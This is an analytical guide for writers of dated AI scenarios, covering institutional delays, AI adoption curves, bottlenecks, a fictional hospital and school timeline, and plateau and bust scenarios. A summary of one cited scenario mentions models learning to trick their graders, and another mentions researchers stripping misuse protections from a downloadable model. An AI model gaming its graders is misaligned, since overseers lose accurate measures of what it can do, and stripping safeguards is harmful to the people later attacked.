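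They could act quickly because eight years of slow work on a different threat had already produced replacements. The American standards agency NIST began looking in 2016 for encryption that could resist quantum computers, and published its first finished standards in 2024. The response was also less united than it looked. The New York Times reported that the security agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but the companies announced no pause in their statement, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued publicly against slowing such work.

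The European Union's AI Act shows how a deadline can move after a law has passed. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its bans on certain uses applied from February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Most rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until no later than December 2027 for systems like these and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The change needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so a writer should take the dates from the latest consolidated text of the act.

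| Institution | Measured from | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOC's program committee | The previous conference | Experimental rules for 2027 | One annual cycle |
| Federal Trade Commission | Opening of its inquiry, summer 2026 | Subpoenas, then demands for testimony | Months |
| State attorneys general | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Lawsuits, June and October 2026 | 3½ to 4 years |
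| European Union | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Rules for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 | More than 5 years, or nearly 7 if delayed to December 2027 |
| Governments at the UN conference | Start of discussions | Decision to develop rules | 13 years, plus 2 for a text |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Joint statement, December 2026 | Own switch to newer encryption | Up to about 7 months |

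These are a few prominent cases, and the length of each delay depends on the starting date chosen. For example, many of the harms the states complain of happened well after 2022. The differences between institutions still make sense. A body that can change its own rules may need only a year, and an agency with existing powers can open a case within months of deciding to. A new law across many countries takes several years, and a decision that needs nearly every government's consent can take more than a decade.

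### A template for institutional responses

A scenario writer can describe each response by filling in five items:

- **Trigger:** the event or complaint that makes the institution act. It should be something its members would notice, which may happen long after the harm begins.
- **Delay:** the time until the response takes effect, and who or what causes the wait.
- **Partial fix:** a change close to what the institution already does, using powers it already has if possible.
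- **Who is left out:** the people the fix does not help, usually because they have no strong watchdog.
- **What remains unsolved:** the part of the problem that survives, and whether it is growing.

The last item triggers the next round, and this link turns Lindblom's sequence of corrections into a plot. In the table below, the first round comes from the STOC case and the second is invented.

| | Round one, 2026 | Round two, 2028–2030 (fictional) |
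|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI makes it easy to write papers that their authors do not understand | The authors of a prize-winning paper cannot answer basic questions about it on stage |
| Delay | One annual cycle | Two years, because the committee cannot find enough examiners |
| Partial fix | Five papers per author, public submissions and explanatory videos | A live oral examination for each paper that reaches the final round |
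| Who is left out | Reviewers, who face about twice as many papers | Researchers who are less fluent in English or cannot get a visa |
| What remains unsolved | The number of papers, and whether a video proves understanding | Rejected papers flood the journals, which have no examiners |

The committee adds one requirement to a conference that otherwise works much as before, without redesigning academic publishing. The burden moves from reviewers to examiners and then to journals. Each round of changes also creates people who want to keep those changes. By 2030, researchers who do well in oral examinations would probably defend the examinations.

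Other institutions should adjust at the same time, each for its own reasons. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a proposal by theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward. If universities adopted it, researchers would have less reason to submit many papers, and the pressure on STOC might ease without the conference changing its own rules. A writer could also have some universities refuse, so that young researchers must prepare for two kinds of job market.

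The table of minimum reductions helps the writer decide how the story continues. If submissions double each year, an annual rule that removes a fifth of them will fail, and the third round should be a burst. The conference might close to outside submissions for a year or split into several smaller conferences. If submissions level off at 2,000, a few additional modest rules may be enough.

### Institutions that never act, and institutions that all act at once

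In many AI stories, governments, courts and professional bodies do nothing while a problem grows for years, usually because the author needs it to get worse. Real institutions do sometimes fail to act, and *Lindblom's lament* treats the strong pull of the status quo as something that theories of gradual change tend to neglect. But inaction needs a cause, so the author should name the people who complained, the people who blocked a response, and what the blockers gained. In the pesticide case, American consumers ate more arsenic than British ones because Congress listened to farmers.

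Scenarios often make the opposite mistake after a dramatic accident. Within weeks the president signs a law, the courts assign blame, rival powers sign a treaty and companies comply. The nearest real example is the response to the cryptographic weaknesses, where a remedy was ready and a few organisations could start using it without anyone else's consent. Even there, the government and the companies appear to have disagreed about whether to continue the research. After an accident with no ready remedy, a company might withdraw a product the same day, a regulator might issue guidance in six months, and a court might rule in four years, when the product no longer exists. At least one institution should probably move in the opposite direction, as the Pentagon did when it set a date for its new command days after the vote in Geneva.

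## How to turn "AI as normal technology" into a dated scenario

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to change how people work. If they are right, institutions that take years to respond may still cope. Their claim that AI is normal technology is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. They regard this future as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. They offer a worldview rather than a story, so a scenario writer has to supply the years, places and people. Their argument is most useful for deciding how long each change should take.

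### Four stages and their speed limits

AI's path runs from invention through innovation and adoption to diffusion. In a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan listed what slows each stage and how to measure progress in it. In plainer words:

| Stage | Example | What slows it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas | Benchmarks |
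| Innovation | An AI code editor | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough for a product | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

A record benchmark score is evidence about only the first row. An author who goes straight from that score to cheaper hospitals or better schools skips the three slower stages.

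Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) dates the spread of electricity from the 1880s to the 1920s, and that of computing from the 1960s to the 2000s.

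The delay is longest where mistakes can kill people. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the essay, notes that many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical tools. Narayanan's main example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Employment forecasts still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan doesn't know of any skill at which radiologists beat AI that would explain this growth, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

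As AI takes over tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time specifying what AI should do and checking that it does so. They compare this to the industrial revolution, which redefined nearly all work. They model the pace on the internet. Over a few decades, most office work came to depend on the internet and some professions disappeared because of it, but it helped people in the great majority of jobs and had small effects on productivity.

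Kapoor and Narayanan's main defence against AI's dangers is resilience, which spreads protection across many measures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they contrast it with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, and they think it gains a few months at most, because freely downloadable models soon catch up. After the first internet worms, for example, companies made software more resilient by paying outsiders to report security flaws, testing software automatically and distributing fixes faster. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

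Slow diffusion supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs, but their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. They admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, and that the American government is bad at this. A scenario that relies on resilience should show someone paying for it.

### What the authors revised

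In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in their newsletter of the same name. Its most useful clarification is that they expect slow effects even if AI improves rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view.

They also distinguished deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature in a day, but nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Instant deployment still makes AI feel faster than earlier technologies. People who bought a computer in the 1990s had often spent years getting used to the idea, while people today have to decide whether to use each new AI tool as soon as it appears. A character in a slow-diffusion story can therefore feel rushed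 while barely changing how they work.

When asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025. They also think detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* gives them some support, since it was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. That record is a good reason not to believe any one scenario, but a weaker reason not to write them, because a dated story shows which delays the argument depends on.

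At least one concrete prediction in "AI as Normal Technology" now looks doubtful, namely that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in early 2025. The prediction has held so far, but a scenario set in 2030 should not depend on it.

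Kapoor and colleagues go further in their November 2026 restatement, calling advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expecting rapid gains in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor said little in 2025 about AI that improves itself, but they and Bommasani now plan to measure progress towards it. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake.

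A scenario based on their current view should therefore include very capable AI from the first page, as well as people who try to remove the bottlenecks.

### Whether "normal" is the right word

Many readers think the name is wrong. If company directors end up relying on AI for most of their big decisions, as Narayanan has suggested they might, the technology is hardly normal in the everyday sense. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that "AI as Normal Technology" is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the essay's argument about jobs but thinks AI's risks are abnormal, because even its developers do not know what dangerous abilities will emerge.

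Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They point out that chatbot companions and delusions encouraged by chatbots surprised most observers. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but thought it would not convey their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to history. The complaint about the word seems right to me, since they have had to explain it so often, but it does not affect their causal argument. Thompson's objection challenges that argument, because slow adoption does not protect against misuse.

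Scenario writers can avoid the dispute by leaving the word out and making a claim that readers can test, such as "Hospitals need eight years to let AI change a dose without a signature."

### A curve for the spread of use

The usual model of how an innovation spreads is the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) gives the equation as

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

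where N is the level of use, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate. Use grows almost exponentially at first, fastest at half the ceiling, and ever more slowly after that. The ratio of used to unused potential, N/(K − N), grows by the same percentage every year, so an assumed ceiling and two data points are enough to fix the whole curve.

The writer has to choose what N measures, because surveys of "AI adoption" produce very different figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data, while about 41% of workers in another survey said they used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, and that the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours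 a week. The share of work hours in which people use AI is a better measure for a scenario.

LEAP has a forecast for this measure. The median expert expects generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours at the end of 2030. The starting point is less clear. Murphy and colleagues showed panellists a baseline of 2% for September 2024, but their report uses 4.1% for that November, because the economists behind the survey had since revised their estimates. With 4.1% and a ceiling of 60%, the calculation goes as follows:

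1. In November 2024 the ratio was 4.1/55.9, or about 0.073.
2. At the end of 2030 it would be 18/42, or about 0.43.
3. It therefore grows almost sixfold in 6.1 years, which makes r about 0.29, or 33% a year.
4. The ratio reaches 1, the midpoint, in late 2033. It reaches 9, which is 90% of the ceiling, in mid-2041.

A curve that starts from 2% is steeper, reaching its midpoint in early 2033 and 90% of its ceiling in the second half of 2038. Newer data fit the 4.1% baseline better. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share of assisted hours at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The curve from 4.1% gives 6.1% for that quarter, while the curve from 2% gives only 3.8%.

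Panellists who saw the wrong baseline may have forecast too little use. They expected use to grow ninefold, which would take it from 4.1% to 37%. But a curve rising to 37% would have passed 8% by spring 2026, so the data do not yet support that much growth.

The ceiling is a guess, and it matters more the later the story is set:

| Ceiling | Spring 2026 | End of 2035 | End of 2040 | Midpoint | 90% of ceiling |
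|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.5% | 27% | 30% | Late 2029 | Late 2035 |
| 60% | 6.1% | 39% | 53% | Late 2033 | Mid-2041 |
| 90% | 6.0% | 44% | 71% | Early 2036 | Spring 2044 |

All three curves fit the 2026 figure about equally well, so an author cannot tell from today's data which ceiling is right. By 2040, the curve with the highest ceiling shows more than twice as much use as the one with the lowest. It also has the latest midpoint, so a late midpoint does not necessarily mean slow progress.

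The forecast is at least as uncertain as the ceiling. The median expert gives a one-in-four chance that AI will assist less than 9% of hours in 2030. Replacing 18% with 9%, while keeping the 60% ceiling, moves the midpoint to about 2043. The growth rate of 0.29 is close to the 0.25 that *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted to firms' use of all kinds of AI from 2017 to 2025, though that fit was loose. The paper assumed a rate of 0.85 for AI agents in the San Francisco Bay Area.

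Stories set outside the United States need a later adoption curve. Nielsen's *AI Use in the Real World* reports that American workers use AI for about twice as large a share of their hours as British or Swedish workers, and more than three times as large a share as German workers. At a growth rate of 0.29 per year, a twofold gap is a lag of about two and a half years, and a threefold gap is a lag of almost four.

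Setting a fixed ceiling also means assuming that AI never becomes useful for new kinds of work. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* avoids this by adding together several logistic curves, one for each wave of technology, with each wave starting before the previous one has finished. A writer who expects capable robots in 2034 could start a second curve then.

### How much a faster step speeds up the whole

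Heavy use of AI need not make an organisation much faster. If AI makes a share *s* of a process instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Making half of it instant doubles the speed, and making 80% instant multiplies it by five. After that, even a perfect AI adds no speed until someone shortens the remaining 20%. If the 80% becomes only ten times as fast, the whole process becomes about 3.6 times as fast.

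Murphy and colleagues, for example, cite an average of 10.5 years from a new drug's first human trial to its American approval. Suppose that finding and preparing the drug takes another five years. If AI made that stage instant, the total would fall from 15.5 years to 10.5, making the process about 1.5 times as fast. If regulators also halved the trial period, the process would be nearly three times as fast, so most of the improvement in this example depends on the regulators.

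The formula applies to waiting time, not hours of labor, so an AI that writes a doctor's notes may save an hour a day without making any operation happen sooner. The formula also assumes that later steps don't slow down, but they often do when a faster first step sends them more work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that rivals in law and scientific research mostly use the time they save to compete harder with each other.

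The FRED Blog's figures allow a rough check for the whole economy. AI saved workers 2.2% of their hours in spring 2026, about a third of the hours in which they used it. If that proportion holds while use rises to 18% of hours, as LEAP forecasts, and all the saved time turns into extra output, AI would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth until 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a "modest" scenario in which AI adds less than half a point by 2030. Combining LEAP's forecast with that scenario assumes that roughly half or more of the saved time never becomes output. Bottlenecks could explain this, and the story should show some.

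### The starting point in 2026

Workers in most occupations use AI, but few tasks have a majority of workers using it. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports on nearly 14,000 American workers surveyed between August 2025 and May 2026. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But among the people who did a given task, the share using AI never exceeded 70%, and it exceeded 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries used AI, although a standard measure of how well it suits their work predicted 61%. The economists link such gaps to sensitive records. AI use was 10.4% among licensed practical nurses. Among special education teachers it was 70.9%, about double the prediction for that group.

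Studies of young workers disagree on whether AI is reducing their employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

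A weak entry-level job market would explain part of this even without AI. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The safest opening for a scenario therefore has few layoffs, less entry-level hiring than before, and characters who disagree about the cause.

Three randomised trials of AI tutors also came out differently:

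- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led the use of Google's tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Stronger students gained most (Google DeepMind, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...*).
- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found small gains from Khan Academy with an AI tutor, similar to those from Khan Academy without one. Students seldom used the tutor.
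- At an American university, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...*, found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

The trials differ in the students' ages, the country and the test, so we can't tell from them why the results differed. Teachers' involvement is a plausible explanation, and the one I use below.

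Medicine has the strongest positive result. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, The Lancet). Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%. American hospitals usually have one radiologist read each mammogram rather than two, so a writer can't assume they would save as much.

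### One hospital group and one school district, 2027 to 2040

The scenario below follows a fictional American group of twelve hospitals and the school district around the largest one. The national figures come from the curve with a 60% ceiling. AI keeps improving throughout, and by 2033 it chooses drug doses better than any pharmacist in every test. Liability law keeps the period going until 2040.

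| End of year | US work hours with AI | Hospital group | School district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | AI drafts doctors' notes in all twelve hospitals. Few nurses or secretaries use it. | The district buys an AI tutor and lets pupils open it when they like. Few do. |
| 2030 | 18% | AI helps to read every mammogram and finds more cancers. The wait for a biopsy grows from 21 days to 35. | Teachers lead tutoring sessions three times a week. Mathematics scores rise, mostly among pupils who were already ahead. |
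| 2033 | 30% | A dosing tool harms 31 kidney patients before anyone notices. The group's insurer now requires a pharmacist to approve every change. | The district moves its human tutors to the weakest pupils and stops grading homework. Teachers examine pupils by interview instead. |
| 2036 | 42% | Two new clinics cut the wait for a biopsy to nine days. The group no longer replaces secretaries who leave. | The state lets interviews count towards graduation, three years after schools began to use them. |
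| 2040 | 53% | Pharmacists check a sample of the AI's doses instead of all of them. The smallest hospital still checks every one. | Average scores are higher than in 2027, and so is the gap between strong and weak pupils. |

The opening is close to what some hospitals already do. *the deployment has already happened* reports that CommonSpirit Health runs about 250 AI tools in more than 150 hospitals, and that Kaiser Permanente has note-taking AI in 40.

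Waiting times for cancer patients show the bottleneck. In the scenario, a woman in 2027 waits 50 days from her scan to treatment: ten for reading the scan and booking, 21 for the biopsy, and 19 for the laboratory and operating theatre. By 2030 AI has eliminated the first ten days, but the queue for biopsies has grown so much that the total is 54 days, longer than before the hospital bought the AI. More patients do learn that they have cancer, however. The total falls to 28 days only when the group opens the clinics.

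The dosing accident leads to small corrections of the kind Lindblom described. AHRQ, the American agency for healthcare quality, recommends measures that might have helped the group catch it sooner, including defining what counts as an AI safety event, giving front-line staff a way to report one, and comparing a tool's results in use with the vendor's figures. The smallest hospital has nobody to make that comparison, so its insurer never relaxes the rule. Its pharmacists spend their days approving doses that are almost always right, and its patients wait longer for their medicines.

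In the scenario, resilience is a dull expense. The group practises working on paper for one weekend a year, and the staff hate it. When ransomware shuts down its systems in 2034, the group cancels four days of operations. A neighbouring group that skipped the practice to save money cancels five weeks of operations.

By 2040, women with breast cancer are better off, and so are pharmacists, because their signatures have become valuable. There are fewer jobs for medical secretaries, mostly without dismissals. The people hurt most are those who would have taken these jobs after leaving school, and nobody counts them. Patients' insurance premiums do not fall, because insurers use AI to refuse claims and hospitals use it to contest the refusals.

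In the schools, pupils who were already good at mathematics gain most. Special education teachers also gain, because AI drafts the individual plans they used to write in the evenings. Weak pupils lose ground until 2033 and recover some of it once they have human tutors. Shy pupils do badly in interviews. The district employs about as many teachers in 2040 as in 2027, because teachers use the time they save on marking to examine pupils. One of the district's 2035 graduates applies to be a medical secretary at the hospital, but the job no longer exists.

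In this story, AI finds the biopsy bottleneck in 2029, but the group then needs a state permit, a loan and twelve trained nurses, and doesn't have them all until 2035. That is why even AI this good doesn't fix the bottleneck within weeks, as a reader might expect. If the state dropped the permit and a robot could do the biopsy, events in the story would have to happen faster.

### An existing attempt: *AI in 2035*

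*AI in 2035*, by the computer scientist Thilo Stadelmann (October 2025), is one of the few dated scenarios that cite Narayanan and Kapoor. It rests on three assumptions. The first is that there is no leap towards AGI and that general-purpose agents are not commercially useful for ten years. The second is that developers learn to design "pro-human" AI, which does not weaken people's autonomy or relationships. The third is that brain-inspired research lets AI keep learning after training and cuts its need for computing power by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

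The scenario has three overlapping phases. From 2025 to 2028, investment cools, and other industries buy the data centers cheaply. From 2027 to 2031, public agencies start buying pro-human AI, and certification spreads much as it did for organic food. From 2030 to 2035, small firms, schools and community centers run their own AI on modest machines, and the large companies no longer dominate the market.

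The second phase is the best part because it gives a mechanism. Public agencies can change a market through what they buy, without waiting for a new law, and competitors then have a reason to follow. Stadelmann says openly that the scenario is meant to be hopeful, not a prediction, and that several chatbots helped draft it from the three assumptions. Stadelmann was struck by how well their answers fitted together, but they all started from the same premises, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the future is plausible.

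The first assumption has held up poorly, because programmers at AI companies already hand most of their coding to agents, nine years before the scenario allows agents to be generally useful. *AI in 2035* also keeps the world familiar by assuming that AI stays limited, which Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology argument does not require. The third assumption is hard to reconcile with the first, because a system that learns continuously at a hundredth of the cost would be a large leap, and many researchers would call it a step towards AGI.

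The outcomes are also too tidy. By 2035 the economy is fairer, mental health is better, communities are healing and international tensions have eased. The large AI companies lose, but hardly any ordinary people do. Stadelmann names institutional inertia and resistance from established companies as the greatest threats, but cheap computing overcomes both in the scenario.

A writer could repair the scenario and keep it hopeful. Agents would work well from the start, but hospitals and schools would be slow to trust them. The pro-human label would arrive in 2029, and a large company would lobby until its own chatbot qualified. Some school districts would pay extra for a stricter label that others could not afford. By 2035, a child's AI tutor might be patient and honest or built to keep the child online, depending on the district.

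## How to write a capability plateau or an investment bust

In Stadelmann's *AI in 2035*, AI stays limited and investment cools, and a reader could easily take a plateau and a bust for a single event. Either can happen without the other, so a writer has to decide about each, which gives four combinations:

| | Bust | No bust |
|---|---|---|
| **Plateau** | Models stop improving, investors notice, and funding collapses | Models stop improving, but companies earn enough from existing ones to pay their debts |
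| **No plateau** | Lenders pull out while models are still improving, because revenue grows too slowly to pay for the data centers | Progress and spending both continue, as they did for most of 2026 |

A capability plateau and an investment bust can each help cause the other. By Cotra's figures, growth in computing power accounted for between a third and a half of all AI progress in the past. If a bust stopped that growth, progress would continue, but it would slow by at least that much, and by more once researchers ran short of computers for their experiments.

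AI can also keep improving on tests without becoming much more useful. Suppose a law firm's AI goes from passing the bar exam to outscoring every human candidate. The partners still read every contract, because the AI gets one in two hundred wrong and they cannot tell which. They see no reason to spend more on it, and they say that AI has stopped improving. An outsider would have to compare test results with customer spending to tell this case from a capability plateau.

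Some data from 2026 would fit such a story. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports on card and invoice data from more than 85,000 American businesses, in which spending by the heaviest AI spenders peaked in July while models kept improving. But that covers only a few months, and heavy users may have learned to waste less.

### What could stop AI from improving

The published plateau stories draw on four main causes, and each would look different from outside.

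| Cause | What goes wrong | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Companies have used up the good text on the internet and have few records of specialised work to train on | Each larger model is barely better than the last, and companies pay heavily for private records |
| Computing power | A war, export controls or a lack of factories cuts the supply of chips | Companies ration use and delay new models, and the price of renting chips rises |
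| Energy | Data centers cannot get enough electricity | Finished chips wait in storage, and progress shifts to countries that build power stations quickly |
| Weak transfer | Training on tasks that a computer can check does not help with open-ended ones | Scores in mathematics and programming keep rising, while judgment and original research do not improve |

The cause of a plateau largely determines whether a bust follows. If the problem is data or weak transfer, companies have less reason to buy chips, so capacity becomes cheap and its owners struggle to repay their loans. If chips or electricity are scarce, every working data center becomes more valuable. Late 2026 looks more like scarcity. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it pays significantly more for computing power bought at short notice than for capacity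 under multi-year contracts.

A plateau also has to last long enough for people to notice it. GO-Science cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. Their length rose 180-fold, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, a quarter without improvement means very little, but a year would mean four missed doublings, which a gap between releases would hardly explain. The measure covers only software, so a writer who chooses weak transfer as the plateau's cause needs another sign, such as experts still rejecting research papers that AI agents write.

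### Slow Burn

In GO-Science's Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because chips are scarce, current AI designs reach their limits, and companies lack good data on many kinds of specialised work. By 2030, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts wherever a computer can check the answer. Skilled people are still better at setting goals, negotiating and making sensitive decisions. AI speeds up AI research but cannot do all of it.

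Many office workers spend the day managing several agents, checking on them now and then rather than handing over the work completely. Job losses fall mainly on junior staff, some of whom take large pay cuts to change careers. Populist parties' campaigns against AI discourage some hospitals, schools and courts from using it. Many young people rely on AI companions for friendship and therapy.

A market correction in 2028 reduces lending and business investment in the UK. Many start-ups collapse, large technology companies survive, and the country avoids a recession. Companies also cut their spending on safety research. By 2030 the market has mostly recovered, and AI companies compete on price. This suits China, which has plenty of energy and factories.

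GO-Science does not explain what sets off the correction. A writer who wants a bust without a technical disappointment could borrow a cause from its Open Frontier scenario, where capability is the same. In that scenario, businesses find that cheap models anyone can download are good enough for most purposes, so the companies that make the best models lose much of their value.

By December 2026, AI could already do much of what GO-Science describes for 2030, including writing most of the code at leading AI companies. In mathematics, at least, AI's proofs of famous open problems cast doubt on GO-Science's claim that AI will still be "limited at producing novel insights" in 2030. The claim may hold better in AI research, where Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in models' work. Nobody yet knows whether progress will slow in 2028. A writer adapting Slow Burn could keep its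 legal and social limits on AI but should raise the level at which AI stops improving.

GO-Science briefly continues the story to 2040. If people never solve the problems of reliability and trust, AI's economic legacy might resemble that of office computing in the 1990s. If researchers find a better design after years of slow progress, institutions might have used the time to prepare, or the breakthrough might catch them unprepared. A writer can use either outcome to move beyond the plateau.

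### The plateau of the Centre for Future Generations

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) starts its plateau much earlier. By late 2025 the large AI companies are hitting a "data wall" because the internet contains only so much good material. Data centers become harder to finance, and a trade war makes an American recession very likely. During 2026, companies train models on tasks that software can grade, but the models learn to trick the graders, and skill in one field does not carry over to others. Developers have more success shrinking models to run on phones.

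At the start of 2027, FrontierAI, a fictional company, bets on one last training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. The story then splits:

- In A Bright Winter, the new agent is only slightly better. The chief executive mentions a possible "AI winter" in an interview, and AI shares plunge. Some start-ups close and others turn to consulting, but tens of millions of people go on using coding assistants, research tools and companions. Investors cautiously return during 2028, and by 2029 most people regard AI as one tool among many.
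- In Decentralised Mayhem, the bet succeeds. A rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, with protections against misuse, and a research group removes these in December 2027. Criminals use the result to attack shops, transport networks and town governments. Governments ban the publication of large models, and small firms have to buy protection from AI companies whose own releases helped cause the trouble.

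A Bright Winter is the only scenario in which the plateau lasts throughout. Decentralised Mayhem begins when the plateau ends, so anyone planning for lasting stagnation has only one scenario to work with.

Models kept improving through 2026, faster at the end of the year than at the beginning, and investment in data centers continued. The scenario by Özcan and colleagues had progress stopping in late 2025 at a "data wall," a shortage of data. They were right that coding agents would be routine by mid-2026 and that AI would improve fastest where a computer can check the result, but they expected that limitation to hold AI back much sooner than it has. A writer can still use their story by moving the data wall to 2028 or later and explaining how companies got past the shortage in 2025.

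FrontierAI's bad interview is worth copying. A careless remark sets off the crash, but two years of weak results had already made one likely. It seems sudden to the public, though anyone who followed the tests would think it overdue.

### A plateau that begins in 2027

METR's evidence of acceleration makes a plateau in 2027 unlikely, so a writer who wants one needs a strong cause, such as a war that halts chip production. AI would already be very capable when progress stopped, but offices, hospitals and schools would have barely begun to reorganise around it.

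Prices would keep falling. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some of that decline comes from research that a plateau would slow, so a writer should assume a slower one. Even if prices fell only threefold a year, a job that costs $10 in December 2026 would cost about 12 cents four years later. An agent that was too expensive to use on every invoice in 2027 could check them all in 2030 without being any more capable.

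Use of AI would also keep growing. On the logistic curve in the previous section, a plateau mainly lowers the ceiling, because AI never becomes good enough for some kinds of work. But even with the lowest ceiling considered there, use more than quadruples between spring 2026 and the end of 2035.

A plateau would increase some dangers. When the best models stop improving, free models can catch up, and nobody can then withdraw abilities that were once available only under a company's supervision. Defenders generally keep pace with attackers in Slow Burn but fall behind in Open Frontier, even though AI is equally capable in both. The plateau doesn't determine which outcome follows, so a writer has to choose.

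### The arithmetic of a bust

Anthropic is the best company to use as a worked example because it went public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. It had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power, which is about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

The 13-year figure is alarming, but it says little about when the company might run out of money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the payment schedule from a slightly later filing:

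| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The strain is greatest between late 2027 and the end of 2030. If Anthropic signed no more contracts, its current revenue would be more than twice the average payment due after 2030. A writer who wants this kind of bust should therefore set it before 2031.

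The next table shows how much money would come in at different growth rates from October 2026 to the end of 2030, when $451.6 billion falls due. It assumes steady growth from $68 billion a year.

| Annual growth in revenue | Total revenue to the end of 2030 | Revenue in 2030 | Share taken by commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $290 billion | $68 billion | 156% |
| 22% | About $450 billion | $140 billion | 100% |
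| 59% | About $900 billion | $390 billion | 50% |
| 100% | $1,770 billion | $930 billion | 26% |

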